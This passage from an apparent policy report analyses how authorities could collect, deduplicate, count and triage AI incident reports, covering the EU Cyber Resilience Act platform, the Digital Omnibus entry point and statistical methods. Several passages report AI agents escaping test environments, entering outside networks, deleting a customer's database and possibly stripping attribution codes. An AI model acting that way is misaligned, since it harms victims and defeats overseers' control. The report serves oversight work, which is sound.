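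AI incident reports are far below that number. The Mitiga executive's estimate of 80 control incidents in four months amounts to 240 a year, which one official could copy out in a 40-hour week. Saving that labour wouldn't justify building a feed. Better reasons are that an automatic check catches errors while the developer still remembers the event, updates attach to the right record, and several authorities can receive the same report at once. Volume would matter more if near misses became reportable, since at the hospital ratio there would be 72,000 of them a year.

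Evaluation results may be a better place to start than incidents. They are far more numerous, and a developer that uses Inspect could send its existing logs to an authority with much less new work than a feed of incident reports would take.

Drug companies without suitable software can report to regulators by typing cases into a web form. EMA offers a web application for this called EVWEB, and the FDA offers a portal. The regulator's system stores each case with the same fields as a report sent from a large company's computer. A portal and an automated feed can therefore supply the same database, as long as both use one schema, so an AI authority could begin with the portal and add the feed later.

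### The Cyber Resilience Act platform

In September 2026 the EU opened a portal of this kind for cybersecurity, but it has no feed. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, now requires manufacturers to report software flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents. They report through the Single Reporting Platform, which belongs to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes reporting in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later.

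The Act can apply to AI companies too. For example, attackers might exploit a flaw in a coding agent that customers install on their own computers, and use it to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. The developer might have to submit a warning through ENISA's platform within 24 hours and report to the AI Office through EU SEND within five days. Whoever is legally responsible for the patient records might also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, so the same event could be reported in three formats.

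A manufacturer files one notification, which goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of one member state. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that CSIRT passes it to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available, and may share some of it with the authorities that enforce product rules. The first CSIRT can delay passing on a report under conditions the Commission set in December 2025. The option to delay matters for unrepaired flaws, because each additional recipient could leak the details.

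The manufacturer has to identify the national team in the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. According to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), this will probably be an engineering site more often than the corporate headquarters. When the platform opened, neither the Commission nor ENISA had published factors for deciding which country qualifies. If a company chooses wrongly, its report may be invalid and it may have to file again. EudraVigilance works out the recipient from the report itself, while ENISA's platform leaves the choice to the company, which may have 24 hours to make it.

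The platform opened on schedule on 11 September, but ENISA published its address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Users sign in through the EU's login service with a second form of identification. The national team confirms an account after its first use, and the company can file reports in the meantime. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, found that the platform worked only in English and had no API through which a company's software could send reports directly. ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting to a later phase and has not set a date.

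ComplexDiscovery examined ENISA's guidance a week before the launch and pointed out that the platform's 72-hour counter can show a report as overdue before 72 hours have passed since the company became aware of the problem. If the platform broke down, ENISA's advice was to wait until it was working again. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* has since provided an emergency email address, for use only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline.

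Lawyers also disagree about the consequences of not filing. The note on Mondaq treats the duty as enforceable from 11 September 2026. ComplexDiscovery observes that the article on penalties did not take effect early, so the fines seem to apply only from 11 December 2027. ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports have arrived. The platform's first months therefore show that the EU can open a common portal on time, but not yet that companies use it or that it helps national teams act sooner.

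### The proposed single entry point

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would go much further by making ENISA responsible for a single entry point for reports under several laws. These include NIS2 (the security of essential services), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR (personal data) and DORA (the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". A company would submit one report, and the system would send each authority the information it is entitled to under its law.

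The entry point would have an API, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act platform at its launch. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes a design with machine-readable standards, access to a company's earlier reports and a fallback for breakdowns. No other EU proposal comes as close to a standardised data feed for incidents.

ENISA would have 18 months from the date the law took effect to build the system. In slides for national officials, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Commission explained that ENISA would pilot the system separately for each law. The Commission would then assess whether the system was reliable and kept information confidential. If the system failed this assessment, companies could have up to 24 months before they had to use it.

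Member states objected to the principle as well as the details. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their case in March 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They made three main arguments:

- A company under attack needs help as well as a form, and national response teams have spent years earning the trust that makes companies call them.
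- Most companies operate in one country or a few, so a European portal would add a layer for them without removing one.
- A single collection of the weaknesses of 27 countries' companies and public services would be a very attractive target, and if it broke down, reporting would stop everywhere.

The six governments instead proposed a public website that would list where companies should report, without storing any reports. They also wanted the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions first. Alignment matters with or without the portal. A shared portal would save a company a second login, but the company would still need a second legal analysis if NIS2 and the GDPR define a reportable event differently.

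The first argument is weaker for AI. A hospital hit by ransomware may well need its national team's help to recover, but a frontier developer whose agent has broken out of a test usually knows more about the agent than the authority does. The agent's victims might still need help. The Commission also answered part of the objection in its February slides, saying that the entry point would only pass reports on and that companies would still deal directly with national authorities.

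The Council, which represents the member states, sided with the critics after a delay. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a trade association's account, Germany and seven other states asked for more time to assess the whole package, and the item came off the Council's agenda at the end of June. A note from the Council's presidency that month, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), had already replaced the European entry point with one national entry point in each state. States would have to "endeavour" to make these work together. ENISA would write open-source software that states could choose to use.

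The Council announced its agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its position keeps the national entry points and adds an EU-level information point, much like the website that the six governments wanted (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The Council would also give companies 96 hours to report a personal data breach, up from 72 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). None of this is law, and negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which could still include a central entry point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

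The Commission's plan did not include AI Act reports. Luxembourg's regulator pointed this out in March and asked for their inclusion, in member state comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A month earlier, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE had made the same request in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) and had also asked for one harmonised template. The title of a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), lists the AI Act among the laws it would amend. But the package changes many other rules, so the title alone does not show that AI incident reports would go through the new entry points.

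Even under the Commission's timetable, if the law had taken effect on 1 July 2027, companies would have started using the entry point for these reports on 1 January 2029 at the earliest, 13 months after the reporting duties for high-risk AI systems begin. National authorities will therefore need their own way to receive the reports from December 2027, and the systems they build will be harder to replace once they are in use.

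### One central store or linked national ones

The AI Act already uses both designs. Reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which acts as a central store, and reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities. The choice between a central store and linked ones therefore mainly concerns high-risk systems, such as hiring software that the same provider sells in many countries.

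A central database reveals a shared fault faster than linked databases do. If employers in five countries discovered in the same week that one product rejects qualified applicants with foreign diplomas, a central database would show all five reports as soon as they arrived. With linked databases, each authority would see one report and have to decide whether to alert the others, unless the systems exchanged new records automatically. The Council's draft covers cross-border notification but lets each state control what it shares.

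The Commission's slides estimate the cost of both designs, although the national figures cover reporting under only two or three laws.

| | One platform at ENISA | 27 national platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | €6 million, plus €500,000 for each added law | €150,000 to €1.5 million each, so about €4 million to €40 million in all |
| Maintenance staff | 8 | 2 to 4 each, so 54 to 108 in all |

Simple national platforms could together cost less to set up than the Commission's proposed central platform, but they would need at least six times as many people to maintain. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the Commission's proposal, because several states have already paid for their systems. Luxembourg's open-source platform, SERIMA, for example, can take reports under several laws. A central platform would also leave some national costs, since national staff would still have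 to receive and handle the reports. On these estimates, adding AI Act reports to a central system would cost about half a million euros.

The damage from a breach is harder to compare. Suppose 270 sensitive reports are spread evenly over 27 countries, and any one database has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. A central store would have a 2% chance of losing all 270 reports. With national stores, the chance that at least one country loses its ten reports would be 42%, if breaches are independent. The average loss is the same, 5.4 reports a year. A central store would lose fewer reports on average only if ENISA protected it better than the typical country protects its own, and a breach of it would still expose 27 times as many reports as a breach of one national store.

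Those breaches might not be independent, either. If most states used ENISA's open-source software, one flaw could expose the data in many national stores at once, and the linked design would lose much of its advantage. Using different software in each country would reduce that risk but make the systems harder to connect.

Drug regulators accepted a central store for European reports, but drug reports are less useful to an attacker than AI reports. Stealing a drug report violates a patient's privacy. An AI incident report under the Code of Practice describes the inputs that produced the harm and the safeguards that failed. That may be enough for someone to repeat the attack on a model that the developer has not yet fixed. Model Reports also include samples from safety tests, and some of those tests concern weapons.

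In February, ENISA presented national officials with a third option, an entry point with no central storage. The system would pass each report to the right authority without keeping a copy, so an intruder could steal only the reports that passed through before someone noticed. But an authority looking for a pattern across countries would have no central database to search. Luxembourg's financial regulator asked how European supervisors would see reports held only in Luxembourg, and pointed out that if ENISA retrieved the data, ENISA would have a central database after all.

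An AI system could divide the record instead. National authorities would keep the full reports, and a central index would hold only a few coded fields for each, such as the incident identifier, the date, the product, the underlying model, the type of harm and the authority holding the full report. The five reports about the hiring software would appear together in the index on the day they arrived, and an official could ask the five authorities for the details. A thief who copied the index would learn which companies had reported problems, which could embarrass them and move their share prices, but would not learn how to reproduce the problems.

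## Turning reports into counts, rates and warnings

An authority has to work out how many events its reports describe. Suppose it receives these nine reports in March. The companies and events are invented.

| Report | Sender | What it describes | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | An intruder in its network on 3 March, apparently an AI agent, operator unknown | 1 |
| 2 | Developer A | Its agent left a test on 3 March and entered an outside network | 1 |
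| 3 | Testing firm | An agent it was testing for A reached the internet on 3 March | 1 |
| 4 | Developer A | An update to report 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Developer B | Its agent posted messages on several websites on 5 March | 2 |
| 6 | Website owner | Unwanted posts on 5 March that mention B's model | 2 |
| 7 | University | Unwanted posts on 5 March, operator unknown | 2, if officials can trace the agent |
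| 8 | Developer C | Its agent deleted a customer's database on 9 March | 3 |
| 9 | C's customer | The loss of the same database | 3 |

An authority that counted reports would publish a total of nine incidents when there were three. The hospital break-in would count twice as much as the deleted database, only because more people reported it.

### Linking reports of one event

The hospital knows which files the intruder opened, developer A knows what instructions the agent had, and the testing firm knows how the agent could have reached the internet. Officials need all three accounts, so deduplication should link the reports without deleting any. Filing every report under the event's identifier also makes a wrong link easy to undo. *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), run by the software company Enkrypt AI, already gives each event one permanent number.

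Software can attach report 4 to report 2 because they share an identifier, then list pairs of reports that have a date and at least one other detail in common, such as the victim, the model or a network address. An official reads each pair and decides whether both reports describe the same incident. Reports 8 and 9 are easy, because the customer knows whose agent it was using. Reports 1 and 2 are harder, because developer A has not named the hospital. The official could ask both reporters for the network address from which the agent connected.

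The breach of Hugging Face followed the same pattern, with Hugging Face going public five days before OpenAI identified its own agents. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, those agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. A table of incidents by model would therefore list the breach twice, and its rows would add up to more than the number of incidents.

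Reports can't be linked when nobody can trace an agent to its operator. If the university in report 7 saw only strange comments from a rented server, officials would record a fourth event. GovAI recommends that the rules require "more reliable agent attribution". Developers could provide this by attaching a registered code to all the traffic their agents send. The code would have to come from network equipment that the agent can't control, since an agent that has broken out of a test might otherwise remove it. Victims would also need to keep their own logs. The Mitiga executive, writing in TechRadar, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence.

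Incident reports have to name the operator as well as the developer. On 28 July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI was running the agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic had built models involved in its incidents, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* If a form has only one box for "responsible company", AISI and a developer could report the same incident in ways that make it look like two separate events.

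Officials can also link reports of separate incidents by mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents between 21 July and 4 August in which agents exceeded their limits during cybersecurity tests. Software that matched reports on date, type of test and type of behaviour might well merge them into one record with a single cause field, though the causes differed. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that confusing the incidents would lead companies to fix the wrong thing.

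### Choosing what to count

Even a correctly linked event can be counted in several ways. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. An authority could accurately record this as one, 10 or 19 incidents.

The same question arises when one developer's agents affect many victims. Live Science reports that OpenAI said its agents affected dozens of third parties. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that the agents had left messages on ten more websites. If each website owner files a report, an authority could count ten incidents or one. It should store the numbers of events, affected organisations and actions in separate fields, and state which one it is publishing.

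Unofficial tallies are hard to compare without an agreed unit for counting incidents. The Mitiga executive's tally has more than 80 incidents from July to October 2026. Manifold Security, which also sells security services, lists 59 over a longer period, from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Readers can't tell from these totals whether Manifold missed incidents or grouped them differently.

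Officials then have to code each event, and they will not always agree. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* includes a small test in which people judged whether database entries matched a precise question. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.56 for a question about injuries from driverless cars and 0.68 for one about chatbots. A language model agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with one another, but only three people rated the first question and four the second. An authority could have a second official code a sample of its records and publish the level of agreement with its counts.

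Recent counts will be too low because companies disclose incidents late. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Suppose that on 30 November an authority knows of eight incidents that began around 21 September. If half of all incidents take longer than 70 days to be disclosed, the eventual total will be about 16. Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting. The correction is probably too small here, because Manifold can measure delays only for incidents that have already been disclosed. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August.

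### Rates and their denominators

A developer whose agents do more work has more opportunities for something to go wrong, so to compare developers, officials need a denominator, the amount of use or testing behind each incident count. Suppose developer A has 30 reports, with duplicates removed, from 3 billion agent-hours (one agent-hour is one agent working for one hour), and developer B has five reports from 0.1 billion.

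| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 5 |
| Agent-hours | 3 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Reports per billion agent-hours | 10 | 50 |
| 95% range, allowing for chance | 7 to 14 | 16 to 117 |

Developer A has six times as many reports as developer B, but B's rate is five times as high. B's rate is also much less certain, because one more report would raise it from 50 to 60 per billion agent-hours. A rate based on no reports is uncertain too. If developer C reports nothing in 0.1 billion agent-hours, its true rate could still be 30 per billion, three times A's. A developer with that rate would expect three incidents in that time, but would have none in about one such period in 20.

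Which company has the higher rate of reports can depend on whether the rate is per task or per hour. Suppose companies A and B each completed a billion tasks with AI agents, and A has 30 reports against B's five. A has the higher rate per task. But if A's agents spend three hours on each task and B's spend six minutes, A has 10 reports per billion hours and B has 50. Rates per hour suit harms that become more likely the longer an agent runs unattended, and rates per task suit harms that depend on how many jobs people hand over. Officials should choose the measure before they see the results, or publish both.

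Test runs and ordinary use need separate denominators, since a combined rate would describe neither. AISI's ten runs out of 122 are 8%, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions against reading this as a failure rate for commercial AI, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do.

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, so regulators have both numbers needed to calculate a collision rate. SB 53 does not require AI incident reports to include any measure of use. The simplest remedy would be for each developer to send the Office of Emergency Services its agent-hours, separated into internal use, testing and customer use, with the summaries of internal-use risk that it already submits.

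A rate still measures only the events that people report. If A reports one in ten of its incidents and B reports all of its own, A's true rate is 100 per billion agent-hours and B is the safer company.

### Comparing shares of reports

When nobody publishes usage figures, analysts can borrow the proportional reporting ratio from drug safety. It is the share of one product's reports that concern a particular problem, divided by the same share for all other products. Suppose an authority has 60 reports about one coding agent, 12 of them about stolen passwords, and 400 reports about other agents, 20 of them about stolen passwords. The shares are 20% and 5%, so the ratio is 4.

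- Share for the coding agent: 12 ÷ 60 = 20%
- Share for all other agents: 20 ÷ 400 = 5%
- Proportional reporting ratio: 20% ÷ 5% = 4

The share of reports that involve password theft is four times as high for this agent as for the others. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 2.1 to 7.8, so the difference is probably real. If the agent had only five reports and one involved password theft, the ratio would also be 4, but the interval would be 0.7 to 24, which is too wide to justify a warning. Drug safety analysts generally want at least three reports of a problem before they treat a high ratio as a signal.

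The ratio can be high because the agent rarely does anything else worth reporting, so it does not show that the agent steals passwords four times as often. The developer can also lower the ratio by reporting more problems of other kinds. If the company began to report minor faults conscientiously and added 240 of them, password theft would fall to 12 of 300 reports, or 4%, and the ratio to 0.8. The warning would disappear even though the agent was no safer.

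This method cannot detect a fault that all agents share. If password theft made up one in five of an agent's reports and 80 of the other agents' 400, the ratio would be exactly 1. Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. An authority that compared 20 agents on 15 problems would calculate 300 ratios, and if each had a 2.5% chance of looking high by accident, seven or eight would be false alarms. The ratio is useful for deciding which reports to read next, but not for ranking or penalising companies.

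### Estimating what nobody reported

Officials can use two overlapping sources to roughly estimate how many events are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecologists, who catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose developers report 40 events in a year and victims report 30. After matching the reports, officials find that 12 events appear in both.

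The developers reported 12 of the victims' 30 events, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all events, their 40 reports imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The authority knows of 58 separate events (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 have not been reported to it. Under-reporting, the share of reportable events that never reach the authority, would be about 42%. Because only 12 events appear in both sources, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 65 to 130.

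The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an event's appearance in one doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. This assumption often fails for AI incidents because victims' complaints prompt developers to search their logs. Suppose developers reported six of the 12 shared events only because a victim had complained. Without those prompts, developers would have reported 34 events, with six in both sources, and the estimate would be 34 × 30 ÷ 6 = 170. The prompts therefore make reporting look more complete than it is. If developers instead skip events that they know a victim has already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

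If two sources are both more likely to pick up severe events, their reports are dependent even when neither source prompts the other. Suppose there are 50 dramatic events and 200 minor ones, and each source independently picks up 60% of the dramatic events and 10% of the minor ones. Each source has 50 events, and 20 appear in both, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 20 = 125, half the true total of 250. If officials had recorded severity, they could apply the formula to each group separately and get the correct figures, 50 and 200.

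Anthropic's searches of its own records are an extreme example of dependence. Its first scan, which covered 141,000 transcripts according to ITPro, found three of the four incidents that its later, much broader scan found. The formula would give a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, implying that the scans missed none. But both scans used AI to search one company's logs, so both would miss an incident that left no recognisable trace in a transcript.

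An estimate based on victims' reports covers only events that had a victim. The Mitiga executive estimates that only about half of the incidents he counted reached an outside party. For events without a victim, an authority would need a different second source, such as reports from employees or outside testers.

Mistakes in linking reports also change the results. If officials missed four of the 12 matches in the original example, they would count 62 events instead of 58 and estimate 150 in total instead of 100. When nobody can trace an agent, officials miss matches, which raises the count slightly and the estimate of unreported events much more.

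### What the public databases can show

Until authorities hold enough reports, analysts must rely mainly on databases built from public sources. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* appeared in mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles.

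The OECD's total is larger partly because of how it groups articles. Its software processes news in four-day windows, so a lawsuit reported months after an injury can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. For the framework paper, researchers searched it for American cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

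The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of those harms came from two entries about large numbers of users or chatbots. Adding up the harms would show an increase of at least five thousandfold on 2024, when the database had two cases.

An event has to pass six filters before it becomes an entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The people running the database must then find the report and judge that it fits their definition of an incident. If each filter let through 80% of the events that reached it, only about 26% would pass all six. The losses are also uneven, because a shocking chatbot reply in English is much more likely to get through than a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist covers it.

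The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm has happened at least a certain number of times. They contain much less about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public data leave out sensitive material such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). On Manifold's list, only 24% of incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only seven (12%) came with the exact model and version, which is too few to compare versions.

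In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute their own incidents to a shared system, but this has not happened as he hoped. He still calls the database the "world's standard measure of AI harms", though a test he co-wrote gives reason to doubt that description for driverless cars.

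*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the database's driverless car incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month and the state up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Shifting the dates by up to six months to allow for slow news coverage did not produce a significant correlation. The database had no incidents in more than half the months, while the paper reports at least one collision in every month of the state's record.

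### Two ways to classify a trend

Abraham and colleagues propose that authorities classify each type of incident by phase, as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic when case counts were unreliable. The six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated, where "endemic" means that a harm persists at a steady level. Their software corrects the counts for late reporting, adjusts them for usage where possible, allows for media attention and looks for lasting shifts.

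For driverless cars, the software assigned the database's figures and the state's to the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should declare the phase, with the software's output as one input. As evidence, they read the database's reports themselves and identified three turning points: the start of Waymo's incidents in California, the arrival of its competitor Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal. The proposal is sensible but largely untested, because they worked backwards from a well-known history and did not convene an independent panel.

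Their study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, had no official record to check against. They estimated usage by counting how many times programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Bookmarks are a better measure of programmers' interest than of how many fakes people made. After these adjustments, reported risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study. The shift held when they changed their assumptions. Their full set of rules labelled the period "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk across the whole field.

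*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses two trends instead of six phases. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates whether exposure is growing and whether harm is growing faster or slower than exposure.

| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
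|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure is falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If there isn't enough evidence to determine one of the trends, the result is "unclassifiable". The paper reached that result for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. For an intentional harm such as fraud, the denominator would be the number of attempts, and failed attempts mostly go unreported.

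In the chatbot case, the paper estimates that chatbots gave harmful or inadequate replies in 2.4 million conversations with Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%. The paper therefore classes the trend as "mitigating", although 1.6 million more conversations went badly. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion characters popular with teenagers, which may respond differently. OpenAI also measured its replies on deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals probably overstate how many ordinary conversations got bad replies.

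The driverless car case has better data. Companies reported 537 crashes to the federal road safety agency in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Although the number of reported crashes nearly doubled, crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. The paper gives "mitigating" a 91% probability.

That probability may be too high. The agency warns that several companies may report the same crash. The paper also estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's own figures, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share and 7.5 with the higher one. If the higher share were correct and a fifth of the 2024 reports but none of the 2025 reports were duplicates, the 2024 rate would also be 7.5, so there would be no improvement. This combination is unlikely,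 but it shows why deduplication has to be equally thorough every year.

Abraham and colleagues used the public database and placed driverless cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025. The two papers share three authors, Mylius, Slattery and McGregor, so their different answers come largely from the data and the method rather than from competing research groups. An authority could reasonably adopt the simpler grid first, because it forces officials to obtain a denominator or admit that they lack one.

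### California's yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the yearly report may be the only official account most people see.

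The summary covers incidents that the Office has reviewed. Since the Office need not review reports from the public, an incident that only a victim reported could be missing. The total may also be very small, because officials decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. If the Office reports no incidents, it should print the legal definition beside the zero, or readers may conclude that no agent broke out of a test all year.

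The Attorney General must produce a separate anonymised summary of reports from employees legally protected as whistleblowers. If a developer and one of its employees report the same event, it could appear in both summaries. Readers could not link the two entries, so the offices would have to compare their records before either publishes.

Removing names does not hide a company's identity when only a handful of companies could have filed the report. In the invented batch, suppose local newspapers had already reported that developer A's agent entered the hospital's network. If a yearly summary then included the line "one developer took 72 days to notice an intrusion into a hospital", readers of those stories could identify developer A and would learn the length of the delay, which was confidential.

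Withholding small numbers is the usual remedy, but readers can sometimes work them out from the totals. Suppose the Office reports nine incidents, with six losses of control and none in two other legal categories, and withholds the figure for the remaining category, deception, as "too small to publish". Anyone can subtract six from nine to get three. To prevent this, the Office would have to withhold a second number or drop the total.

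Companies can work out one another's figures from published totals, as they can with pooled forecasts. If only two developers filed reports and the summary gives a total of four, a developer that filed three knows that its competitor filed one.

The Office could publish ranges, such as "one to four", or combine several years, but either would make year-to-year changes harder to see. It could also keep the summary broad and use a separate power in SB 53 to send individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks. When a company has already made an incident public, the most useful step would be to ask for permission to name the company. Federal crash data already name the companies behind driverless cars, so the framework paper could calculate that Waymo accounts for 68% of the reports.

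## What happens after a report arrives: triage, investigation and sharing

When a report arrives, officials have to decide how soon someone must act on it, a step that emergency services call triage. The harm that officials can still prevent is a better guide to urgency than the harm already done. They can calculate rates and trends at the end of the year.

Of the three invented events from March (the intruder in the hospital's network, the posts on websites and the deleted database), only the deletion has definitely caused a loss on the first day, to developer C's customer, which owned the database. A ranking by harm done would therefore put the database first. But a quick phone call can't restore it, whereas an intruder still inside the hospital's network could do much more harm within the hour.

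| Event | First question | First calls | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the hospital | Is it still connected? | The hospital, the national cybersecurity agency and any developer that might be running the agent | Within the hour |
| Deleted database | Is the same agent working for other customers? | Developer C | The same day |
| Posts on websites | Are other sites affected? | Developer B | Within the week |

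In the hospital case, officials also need to ask which accounts the agent is using. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several tools and connected services. Someone has to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions at each service. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can react. An authority that hears of an incident days later will therefore rarely be able to stop it, and will often help most by calling people who could be affected next.

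The authority needs staff to make those decisions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that institutions appoint staff and write procedures while they develop reporting duties, and scale both to the number and severity of the incidents they expect. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the organisers' account of a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, states that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on it.

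The authority won't need to investigate most reports. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system investigates its own serious incidents, and the national authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. An investigation by the authority is most useful when the company and the victim disagree, or when other products could have the same fault. If developer C says that its customer ordered the deletion and the customer denies it, officials need to see the logs. They can probably close the case if developer B admits that its agent posted the messages and removes them.

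### When to alert other countries

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials check each incident against eight criteria in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

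| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the event? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude it, as with some military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? | If so, escalate, even without confirmed harm |
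| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic"? | Needed for escalation under criterion 6 |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries? | Escalate if the harm is also severe |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Strengthens the case for escalation |
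| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? | If so, alert |

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth follows the EU's DORA, which requires financial firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which step and on what evidence, then altered some of the facts to see when the result would change. They escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries.

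One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Because the causation test comes before the weapons test, doubt about AI's role can end a case before officials consider how dangerous it is. But the first criterion allows for degrees of confidence, so a cautious official might have kept the case open.

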